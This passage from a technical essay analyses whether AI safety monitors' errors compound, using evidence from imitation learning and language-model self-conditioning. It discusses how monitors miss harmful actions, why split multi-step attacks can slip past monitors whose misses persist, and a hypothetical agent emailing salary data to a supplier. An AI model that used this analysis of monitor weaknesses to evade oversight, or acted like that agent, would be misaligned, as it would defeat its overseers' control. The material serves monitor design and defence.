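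de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. This works well on recordings, where the light is on during most of the braking, but on the road the light never comes on unless the policy has already braked. A policy with the dashboard hidden has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as a hidden common cause, which produces both the braking and the light.

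De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in five tasks: MountainCar (driving a car out of a valley), Hopper (making a one-legged robot hop), and three Atari games. In the Atari games, they showed the previous action as a symbol on the screen. They trained the same networks on the same demonstrations with and without the previous action. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. When they were run on the tasks, the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had the lower loss on held-out recordings but scored worse in the game.

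Statistics from the recordings could not distinguish the misleading input from the true causes of the expert's action. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the misleading input, the previous action, shared 0.65 bits. After accounting for the preceding state and action, all three figures were below 0.03 bits, because each input was almost entirely predictable from that state and action.

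De Haan and colleagues therefore had to find the true causes by experiment. They trained a single network to act with any combination of inputs hidden, then tried different combinations in the task itself. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost reward. This is good evidence that the previous action was responsible for the loss, although the researchers had deliberately added it to the inputs.

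They also report a more natural case from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one received the car's past positions as input.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

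The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove worse. The number of collisions varied too much for that difference alone to be convincing, but the policy did worse on all three driving measures. The experiment does not show that the policy was copying its past actions, since a history of positions also contains other information.

### Inertia in simulated driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a failure they call the inertia problem. Inertia in general is the tendency to repeat the previous output even when the situation has changed. Their policy received one camera image and the car's current speed, but not its previous action. The speed was enough to cause the problem because, in the recordings, a car standing still at one moment, for example at a red light, is nearly always still standing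 at the next. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had difficulty starting again.

More training data could make this worse. In an unfamiliar, empty town with new weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 90.67% of its trips, and one trained on 100 hours completed only 55.33%. The share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. Inertia did not cause all of these timeouts, but the share of trips on which the car stood still for at least eight seconds before the time limit also increased with the amount of data. Codevilla and colleagues explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so additional hours mainly add more examples of those behaviours.

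The effect depended on the conditions. In the new town with familiar weather, the policy with more data completed more trips (72.33% against 66%) and had fewer timeouts. In the training town, the two policies performed almost equally well. Codevilla and colleagues also found that results could change considerably with the random seed used in training, so the size of the drop in any one comparison is uncertain.

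Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem, because it encouraged the network to use visual evidence of whether the car should be moving. This raised the completion rate from 66% to 90% in the empty new town with new weather, though some cars still got stuck.

A policy can have this problem even when its previous action or speed isn't a separate input. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen and colleagues study policies that receive several past observations, from which a network can work out what it did before. They call the result the copycat problem and treat it as a common special case of the confusion that de Haan and colleagues described. Their remedy needs only recordings, not trials in the environment, because they know in advance which information is misleading. *Resolving Copycat Problems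 in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports a method that outperforms the earlier remedies.

A monitor's verdicts can be as repetitive as a driver's actions. In OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, the reviewer denied seven of 720 requests, so a rule that always repeated the last verdict would agree with at least 98% of its decisions. A developer who trains a monitor on transcripts that include correct earlier verdicts would give it the same shortcut that the driving policies learned. This is an inference from driving and games, not a result about monitors. It applies less directly to a general language model that is only prompted to act as a monitor, because it has not had this training.

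### What compounding depends on

Errors compound in policies learned by imitation because each action affects the policy's next state. If each state were unrelated to the last, a policy with a 1% error rate would average one mistake per 100 steps, however badly it handled unfamiliar states.

For errors to compound, the policy must also do worse in the later states than in the states the expert visits. These later states can combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. For example, clear roads and stationary cars are both familiar, but the recordings contain few examples of the two together because an expert rarely sits still on a clear road.

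Finally, recovery has to be hard, either because the task makes it impossible, as in the tasks that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed, or because the policy has not learned how to recover. The policy driving the stalled cars had not learned this. It only had to accelerate, but while the cars stood still, their speed remained zero and the policy kept receiving the input that had made it wait.

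## Under what conditions would a monitor's errors compound in the same way?

A monitor's errors compound only if a wrong verdict makes its later judgments worse or changes what the agent does. When a policy steers a car towards a ditch, the mistake changes what the car has to do next, but a monitor's mistake often changes nothing outside the monitor. In the earlier example of an agent that emails salary data to a supplier, the email is harmful whether or not the monitor passed the copying of the salary table.

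### A two-state model

Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous verdict was right or wrong. The fresh error rate $a$ and error persistence $b$ then determine how errors build up. This two-state model is an illustration, not a published finding about monitors. If $e_t$ is the chance that verdict $t$ is wrong, then

$$e_{t+1} = a(1-e_t) + b\,e_t = a + (b-a)\,e_t.$$

The error rate settles at the value where $e_{t+1} = e_t$, which is $a/(1-b+a)$. A monitor that has just made an error is more likely to be wrong next time than one that has not, and this influence fades as $(b-a)^k$ after $k$ more verdicts. With a fresh error rate of 2% and no error before the first verdict, the model gives these results:

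| Error persistence $b$ | Long-run error rate | Influence left after 10 verdicts | Expected errors in 10 verdicts | Expected errors in 100 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | none | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | under 0.1% | 0.35 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.7% | 28% | 0.78 | 15.4 |
| 0.98 | 50% | 66% | 0.98 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 1.04 | 57.5 |

When $b$ is 0.5, an error makes the next verdict 25 times as likely to be wrong, yet the long-run error rate less than doubles, because errors are rare to begin with and a run of them lasts only two verdicts on average. The long-run rate rises much faster when $b$ is close to 1. Raising $b$ from 0.9 to 0.98 triples the rate.

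For any $b$ below 1, the total number of errors eventually grows in proportion to the length of the session. If $b$ is 1, the monitor never recovers, and the total grows quadratically, as Ross and Bagnell described for policies.

Short tests can't distinguish these cases. Over ten verdicts, a monitor with $b = 0.9$ makes 0.78 errors on average and one that never recovers makes 1.04. Over 100 verdicts, the one that never recovers makes almost four times as many errors.

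The same equation describes some language models that read their own output. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, asked models the same question repeatedly, showing them their previous answer each time. They estimated from a single round how often a model kept a right answer and how often it fixed a wrong one. The accuracy predicted from these two rates closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds, across eight models and eight datasets. But the models saw only their latest answer, so the experiment satisfied the main assumption by design, whereas Codex's reviewer can see many earlier verdicts at once. A monitor also judges a new action each time instead of the same one again.

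With a longer memory, a monitor's average error rate can be misleading. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that answer questions from a store of records and add their answers to it. The more false records an agent retrieved, the more likely it was to copy the falsehood. In 220 runs that began with 90% of the records false, most ended with the store either nearly clean or nearly all false. Only 3.6% ended in a middle range that would have held 20.6% of evenly spread results. A monitor would rarely start from such a bad history. Still, if it also becomes more likely to repeat an error as its past errors accumulate, an average error rate of 10% could mean that it is wrong almost throughout one session in ten and makes few errors in the rest.

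$a$ and $b$ are also not fixed properties of a model. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave language models another model's worked solution to an arithmetic problem and checked whether their answers changed. Of the 419 problems Llama 3.2 had answered correctly, it got 114 wrong after seeing Mistral's solutions. Mistral got only 10 of its 173 wrong after seeing Llama's. Reitich treats checks that only give a verdict as a separate case, so these figures do not estimate a monitor's error rates, but they suggest that a developer should measure $a$ and $b$ on the actual monitor, prompt and traffic.

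Even then, difficult transcripts can create a large gap between $a$ and $b$ without any drift. Suppose a monitor is wrong 1% of the time in nine sessions out of ten and 30% of the time in the other one, and no verdict affects any other. Pooling the sessions gives $a$ of about 3% and $b$ of about 23%.

### Accumulation without drift

The calculation by Wu and colleagues for missed attacks applies to false alarms too. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's auto mode, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 independent checks is

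$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 55\%.$$

Clearing the monitor's memory would not help, because the errors do not come from its memory.

Drift can reduce the share of sessions with a false alarm. If the average rate stays at 0.4% but each false alarm starts a run of ten on average, only about 8% of 200-check sessions contain a false alarm, but those sessions contain about ten each. A developer who measures only the share of sessions with a false alarm would conclude that the drifting monitor was better.

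Reasoning monitors can differ widely in how often repeated checking leads them to flag an error-free solution. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight language models check physics solutions one step at a time, and counted a solution as flagged if the monitor flagged any step. Claude Fable 5 passed 96.7% of the error-free solutions and DeepSeek's V4 Flash passed 17.8%. If a solution has ten steps and the monitor's errors are independent, these pass rates correspond to false alarm rates of about 0.3% and 16% per step.

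DeepSeek passed even fewer error-free solutions, 7.8%, when it judged each solution as a whole, so accumulation does not explain all of its poor result. Earlier verdicts are not an obvious explanation either, because the monitors did not receive their own, although the prompt told them to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps.

### How correct verdicts can cause a miss

A monitor can also show inertia when it has made no earlier mistakes. After a long run of correct "safe" verdicts, it may keep answering "safe" when the first harmful action occurs. The two-state model does not capture this problem because it uses the same fresh error rate whether or not the right answer has just changed.

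Take a monitor that is wrong 2% of the time when it examines an action, but 30% of the time simply repeats its last verdict. In a session of 100 actions with one harmful action in the middle, its miss rate on that action is

$$0.3 \times 0.98 + 0.7 \times 0.02 \approx 31\%.$$

Without the copying, the miss rate would be 2%. Copying raises the overall error rate only from 2% to about 2.6%, because repeating "safe" causes no errors while the actions are safe. The monitor also wrongly flags the harmless action that follows a harmful one about 22% of the time, usually because it repeats its correct flag on the harmful action.

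Driving policies that copy their last action have the same problem. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that knowing past actions is still often essential for smooth control. A monitor may need smoothness less, since its purpose is to report sudden changes from "safe" to "unsafe".

### Misses and false alarms

The two-state model also treats all errors alike, although a miss adds "safe" to the monitor's history and a false alarm adds "unsafe". If the monitor tends to repeat its last label, a miss makes it more likely to miss the next harmful action but less likely to flag a harmless one. A false alarm has the opposite effects, so it may help the monitor catch the next harmful action.

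A single figure for $b$ would mostly describe false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with the rates that Anthropic first reported for the complete classifier, 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses, would raise about 400 false alarms and miss 17 harmful actions in 100,000 actions. A tester could therefore find that errors overall hardly persist and still know almost nothing about whether misses persist.

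A miss can lead to another miss only if the session contains a later harmful action. In a session of 200 actions with two harmful ones, a miss can cause at most one more miss, while a false alarm can cause up to 197 more false alarms because the other 198 actions are harmless.

Persistent misses matter most when an attacker splits a harmful goal into many steps, because the monitor then has several chances to catch it. The median attack in the study by Pramod and colleagues had seven requests. If a monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each request, it would miss all seven about four times in a million. If it had a 17% chance of missing the first and a 90% chance of missing each later request after a miss, it would miss all seven 9% of the time. The 90% is invented, and real attackers choose requests that are harder to detect than an average harmful action. Still, if misses persist,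 a low miss rate on single actions is weak evidence that a monitor will catch a long attack.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A carried verdict can distort a later judgment by making old evidence look new. Suppose one session in 100 involves a harmful plan, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 99. The agent copies a salary table that nobody asked for, which is five times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 5). Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 5 to 99, or a 4.8% chance of harm.

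At the next step, the monitor reads the transcript again, together with its own note that the session looks suspicious. It wrote that note only because of the copying, so the note should not change the odds. If the monitor treats the note as a second clue of equal strength, the odds rise to 25 to 99 and the chance of harm to 20%. Counting the clue a third time gives 125 to 99, or 56%. A monitor with a threshold of 50% would now raise an alarm, although nothing has happened since the first clue.

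Reassuring evidence can cause misses in the same way. If a monitor starts with a 20% probability that a session is harmful, a fact that is five times as likely in a harmless session should lower that probability to 4.8%. Counting the fact three times lowers it to 0.2%. New evidence of harm would then have to be 25 times as strong to bring the monitor to the same conclusion as if it had counted the fact once.

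Engineers who combine data from networks of sensors call this "data incest". *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) gives an example with two agents who exchange information. The first agent's initial information returns to it two rounds later by two different paths, and the agent counts that information twice.

Some language models make this mistake when they read their own scores. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to estimate the chance that a statement was true from a set of reports. They then added eight reports that only relayed existing evidence, each quoting the model's previous score. The prompt gave each report's source, so the score should have stayed the same. With ordinary fine-tuning, it moved by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to raise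 an estimate of 4.8% to 12%. Adding training examples in which relayed reports should leave the score unchanged cut the movement by about 90%.

The strongest models can avoid double counting when a prompt describes the evidence precisely. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and stated exactly how strongly the reports from each source depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly as probability theory requires. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three copies of one report as about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. Together, the three copies should have multiplied the odds by about 1.9, the same as a single report, but Haiku's weighting multiplied them by about 6.

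Telling a model to count each source only once is a risky remedy. Shao and colleagues found that this instruction moved Haiku closer to the correct answer when the reports were copies, but further from it when they were independent. It also made the two stronger models worse on independent reports, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence.

An earlier verdict sometimes adds to what a monitor can learn from the rest of its input. Codex's reviewer, for example, can run read-only checks, and if the results are no longer in its input, the old verdict may be the only trace of them. A verdict can also add some information if the monitor's judgments vary at random, because two readings of the same transcript are then slightly better than one. But to weigh it correctly, the monitor would have to know how much the verdict adds to what it can already see. Shao and colleagues supplied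 that information in their prompts, but ordinary transcripts don't include it.

### When a filter forgets a wrong belief

A monitor can carry its belief forward without counting anything twice. A Bayesian filter takes its previous belief as the starting point and updates it using only the new observation. It assumes a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and each observation depends on the current state. For a monitor, the hidden state might be whether the agent is following a harmful plan. If $\pi_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ after observation $o_t$, and $A_{s's}$ is the chance of moving from state $s'$ to state $s$, the update is

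$$\pi_t(s) \propto P(o_t \mid s)\sum_{s'} A_{s's}\,\pi_{t-1}(s').$$

In the salary example, assume the agent's intentions do not change. The filter's suspicion is 4.8% after the copying. If the agent next writes the delivery report, an action that is equally likely with or without a harmful plan, the suspicion stays at 4.8%. Carrying the belief forward does no harm here because the filter does not count the copying as evidence again.

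Researchers have built monitors this way. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses a two-state filter to estimate, as a model reasons, whether the model will eventually succeed. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) computes the risk that a system will break a safety rule, and deliberately overestimates that risk when the system's exact behaviour is uncertain.

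A filter can still start with a wrong belief, but it recovers if it is stable, meaning that two copies with different starting beliefs end up agreeing when they receive the same observations. *Discrete time nonlinear filters with informative observations are stable* (van Handel, 2008) describes two ways this can happen. The hidden state's starting value may stop affecting its later values, so that a wrong belief about the start no longer matters. Or the observations may reveal enough about the current state to outweigh the starting belief.

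The filter can fail to forget even when the hidden state is ergodic, which roughly means that the state's long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting point. To rule this out, the state must mix strongly enough or the observations must contain a suitable kind of noise. *Stochastic Analysis Seminar on Filtering Theory* (2014) notes that Kunita's 1971 general proof for ergodic states has an error in a key step.

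van Handel proves that sufficiently informative observations make a filter stable however the hidden state behaves. The starting belief must not rule out observations that can really occur, and the result does not guarantee a fast recovery. In one of his examples, the hidden state is a fixed number and each observation is that number plus random noise. With a starting variance equal to that of the noise, the gap between two filters' estimates shrinks to 10% after nine observations but reaches 1% only after 99. In the two-state model with $b = 0.9$, the influence of an error falls to 1% after 36 verdicts.

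Judging whether an agent has a harmful plan is simpler than estimating a number, and a filter can recover quickly from a moderate mistake. If a wrong belief makes the odds of harm ten times too low, two clues that each have a likelihood ratio of 5 more than make up for it. But if the filter has set the probability of harm to zero and doesn't allow for the agent's intentions to change, no evidence will raise it. A monitor has the same problem if it carries forward a verdict of "safe" and treats it as final.

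A monitor's recovery would have to come mostly from new evidence. Once the salary table is in the agent's working folder, it stays there until somebody removes it, so the danger does not fade with time. The next two actions, writing the report and compressing the folder, reveal little. Only the email provides strong evidence, and the monitor needs to update correctly then.

A language model may not update like a filter. It may give the email too little weight because of its earlier verdict, or it may count the copying and that verdict as separate evidence. Codex's reviewer risks this double counting because its session contains both old evidence and old verdicts. A monitor that carries forward only its belief and reads only the new action avoids double counting, but it cannot correct an earlier mistake about the salary table.

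### Passive and gating monitors

Spencer and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy's past action can affect its next one. The action can be part of the policy's input, or it can change the environment that the policy then observes. A passive monitor doesn't change the environment, so its past verdicts can affect later ones only as input. If the monitor is also stateless, it doesn't receive its past verdicts as input, so one wrong verdict cannot cause another.

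Even a passive monitor that reads its old verdicts can recover from a mistake more easily than a car near a ditch. If a perfect judge took over after a mistake, it could get the next verdict right, provided the transcript still held the evidence. One mistake therefore adds at most one error to the total, which means $u = 1$ in the bound by Ross and colleagues. Foster and colleagues call $u$ the recoverability parameter. The total number of errors over $T$ verdicts is then at most $T$ times the error rate, provided the developer measures that rate while the monitor reads its own history.

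An error rate measured with correct histories gives a much weaker guarantee. Spencer and colleagues show that the guarantee's strength depends on the variety of the training data. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate on that data, and no situation is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, the extra cost is at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. Suppose the previous verdict is wrong in 2% of a passive monitor's training examples but in 20% of its inputs in use, and nothing else differs, so $C$ is 10. With $T = 200$ verdicts and $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, the bound is 2 errors. If the training examples contain no wrong previous verdicts, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound of 40 errors applies.

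Spencer and colleagues also dispute the explanation that de Haan and colleagues gave for policies that copy their past actions. They attribute the copying to limited data or to a model that cannot represent the expert, either of which leaves errors concentrated in the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce. They see no hidden cause, since the policy can observe everything that influences the expert. If they are right, a monitor trained on enough histories that contain errors could learn when to disregard its earlier verdicts.

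A gating monitor's errors can also compound by the second route, because its verdicts change what the agent does. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish their agents, whose errors circulate inside one system, from predictive policing, where a forecast affects the world and therefore the data used for the next forecast. A gate has less control than a driving policy because it cannot choose the agent's next action. But $u$ can be much larger than 1 when a wrong approval lets the agent delete files that nobody can restore.

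The agent's reaction to an error may make the next judgment harder or easier. If the agent retries a wrongly denied action in another form, the new attempt can look like evasion and cause a second false alarm, even at a stateless gate. A wrong approval can lead to clearer evidence of harm, as the email does once the salary table is in the working folder.

The theorems about filters do not cover a gate, because they assume that the filter's estimate does not affect how the hidden state develops. A gate can also prevent the observations that would correct its mistakes. If it wrongly stops the agent from opening a harmless file, the contents never appear in the transcript. A passive monitor that made the same mistake would receive them at the next step.

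## Do sequence models that read their own errors make more of them?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of its input for the next. Developers usually train such models by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a real text from the real tokens before it. In use, the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Behaviour cloning has the same problem, with the text so far corresponding to the state and the next token to the action.

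### The dispute over exposure bias

Many researchers believed that exposure bias made errors build up as a text got longer, and developed several alternatives to teacher forcing. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) objected in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that hardly anyone had measured the problem.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 more words. The prefix came from either the real article or the model, and the model then continued the text. If exposure bias is serious, the model should do much better after a real prefix, and longer prefixes should widen the gap.

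Their first measure, EB-M, is a ratio of quality scores:

$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{quality after a real prefix}}{\text{quality after the model's own prefix}}$$

It came to about 1.01 or less on several automatic scores. Their other measure, EB-C, looks at the model's probabilities for the next word:

$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_M}\left[d\big(P_M(\cdot\mid w),\,P_D(\cdot\mid w)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_D}\left[d\big(P_M(\cdot\mid w),\,P_D(\cdot\mid w)\big)\right]}$$

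Here $w$ is the prefix, $P_M$ is the model's distribution, $P_D$ is the distribution of real text, and $d$ is a distance between two distributions. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so He and colleagues treated the output of a large model as the real text and trained a smaller model on it. EB-C was between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not rise with prefix length. When they shuffled the words of a real prefix, EB-C rose to about 1.9, so the measure can detect a bad prefix.

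Human raters also saw little difference in quality, giving the continuations an average score of 3.61 on a scale from 0 to 5 after 60 real words and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own. The model could even recover from shuffled prefixes, since the damage shrank as it wrote more. He and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes usually stay close enough to real text for it to cope with them.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with log loss, and they compare a model's errors with the bound that Ross and Bagnell proved for policies. At each token, they measure how far the model's probabilities $p$ are from those of a reference model $o$, using the expected value of $\log(o/p)$ under the reference. Let $\epsilon_{\le l}$ be the average of this error over the first $l$ tokens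 when the model reads real text, and $R_{\le l}$ its total when the model reads its own. The accumulated error and the excess error are

$$\text{AccErr}(l) = \frac{R_{\le l}}{\epsilon_{\le l}}, \qquad \text{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R_{\le l} - l\,\epsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\epsilon_{\le l}} \times 100\%.$$

If reading its own text did not increase a model's error, the accumulated error would equal $l$ and the excess would be zero. For example, a model with an average error of 0.5 on real text would then have a total error of 50 after 100 tokens of its own text. If the total is 60 instead, the excess is 20%.

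They gave the smallest GPT-2 model 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each and let it continue up to a length of 512. The reference was a GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, and the excess depended heavily on how the model chose its tokens:

| How the model chose tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
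| Always the most likely token | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search (the most likely of several candidate texts) | 70% | 81% |
| At random, by the model's probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| At random, with the probabilities evened out somewhat | 25% | 16% |

In human text, only about 3% of four-token sequences were repeats. The model was equally accurate on real text in all four cases, so an open-loop test could not have told them apart. Perplexity, the standard score for language models, is an open-loop test. Its correlation was 0.9997 with the error per token on real text, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text.

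Although growth was almost quadratic, the 61% excess means that the total error was only 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation, whereas the quadratic bound would allow several hundred times. That bound is only a rough comparison here, because Ross and Bagnell's proof assumes that the loss at each step is at most 1, and a log ratio can be larger.

### Why the two measurements disagree

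EB-C and excess error both compare a model's error on its own text with its error on real text, so an EB-C of 1.02 corresponds roughly to an excess error of 2%. Arora and colleagues found an excess error of 39% even when the model sampled tokens at random according to its own probabilities, which is the method He and colleagues mainly used.

Length explains part of the gap. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grew roughly in proportion to length. An excess of 39% after about 500 tokens would then mean an average of about 5% over the first 60, which is much closer to the earlier results. But He and colleagues saw no upward trend, even with prefixes of 80 and 100 words.

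The choice of distance also matters. Unlike the distances in EB-C, a log ratio has no fixed maximum, so a few tokens to which the model gave almost no probability can dominate the total. The reference model may also introduce error. It was exact by construction in the EB-C experiment, but the GPT-2 reference only approximates real text. After several hundred tokens of another model's writing, the reference model's input may be unlike anything in its training data.

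Arora and colleagues object that the earlier measurements rest on an informal definition of exposure bias, and He and colleagues had already described their own measures as proxies. The results are compatible if the effect is small in short passages and grows in long ones, especially when a model always picks the most likely token.

### Wrong answers in a model's own history

More recent experiments test large models on tasks with a definite right answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

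Even models that were nearly perfect on the first turn soon failed. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69 (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when they did not have to keep a running total, so the main difficulty was carrying the total forward.

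Accuracy could fall because the input gets longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later answers count as wrong.

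When the history was entirely correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect. But when the history contained errors, the large models also became less accurate at turn 100, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because models learn from examples in their input, and a history full of wrong answers looks like examples of how to do the task badly. Larger models are better at learning from such examples, so size alone does not protect them.

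By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they seem to have worked much as a stateless monitor does. Training that rewarded right answers rather than likely continuations may also have helped. Ordinary Gemma 3 models still did worse with errors in their history, even when told to think step by step.

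Sinha and colleagues also tried several cheaper remedies:

- Telling models to check and recalculate the old total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.
- Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running total because the last total contains everything the model needs, whereas a monitor often needs older evidence as well.
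- Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped only a little.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of AI agents' failed runs and estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures on three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. Nobody changed the history in those runs to test whether earlier errors caused the failures, so the agents might have failed anyway.

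### Contextual drag

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that mistakes in the input can also make reasoning models less accurate. They gave each model a problem with one or two wrong draft solutions, written by that model or another. The prompt told the model to check each draft and then write its own solution. Across 11 models and 8 tasks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models solved the problem without a draft.

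The drop varied widely between models. On a set of 21 competition problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 58.6% to 20.5% and GPT-5's from 91.1% to 84.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on competition mathematics, with sets of 10 to 21 problems, so small differences mean little. They also restricted every task to problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, so a draft had more room to change the result than it would on an average problem.

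Part of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in accuracy came from the instruction to check the draft. Without it, the model's accuracy on the 21 problems was 42.3%, about twice as high. The instruction affected other models less, and some did better with it on certain tasks.

Cheng and colleagues measured how a draft influences a model's answer in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt forms a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one attempt into another. After reading a wrong draft, models produced attempts that were closer to it in structure than those they produced without one. They followed part of the draft's approach even when they did not copy its answer.

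A model that knows a draft is wrong can still be influenced by it. The table gives accuracy on 132 difficult multiple-choice science questions. In the third column, the prompt repeatedly stated that the draft was wrong. The last column includes only attempts in which the model correctly judged the draft wrong without being told, so it omits some questions.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Model judged the draft wrong |
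|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% | 66.0% |

The label helped all four models here, though perhaps partly by ruling out one of the possible answers. On ten competition problems without multiple choice, GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label (25.0%) than without it (43.8%). The last column favours the models because it keeps only their successful checks, yet GPT-OSS-20B still lost about 20 points. Nemotron-32B, however, recovered almost fully.

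Mistakes can also build up when a model repeatedly revises its own work. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round when it received its previous solution as a draft. Taking a majority vote over separate attempts made it more accurate.

Cheng and colleagues tested three partial fixes. In the first, the model revised the draft before using it. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the science questions from 16.9% to 33.3%, but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 34.2% to 27.0%. In the second, the model planned its approach before seeing the draft, then kept only the parts of the draft that fitted the plan. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy to 43.7% and Qwen3-32B's to 58.4%, close to their accuracy without a draft. It worked less well on code, where Qwen3-32B reached 62.9%, compared with 75.8% without a draft. These two methods at least double the computation needed.

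The third fix was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. Its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of competition problems, but by only two to seven points on three others. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. A monitor trained to discount its earlier judgments might likewise benefit less from the correct ones.

The two papers used different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether reasoning solves the problem. In the running-total task, a thinking model could ignore its old answers and redo a simple calculation. Cheng and colleagues gave models complete but flawed arguments about hard problems and told them to examine those arguments.

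Some models recover well from mistakes in the middle of their own reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let models begin a solution, planted an error in it and had them continue. On school-level word problems, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still reached the right answer 89.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% without the planted error. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 43.1%. Across the six models other than R1, the average drop was 61.6 points. The planted errors were often simple, such as a misplaced decimal point, and Silver and colleagues warn that models may spot them more easily than natural ones.

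### A classifier that reads its last output

Dialogue state tracking is an older task that looks more like monitoring. In a booking assistant, the tracker keeps a list of what the user wants, such as a cheap hotel in the north of the city. It updates the list after each message, and many trackers read their previous list as part of the input. *Correctable-DST* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mismatch as in teacher forcing, because developers train these trackers with the correct previous list and then run them with the list the tracker itself produced.

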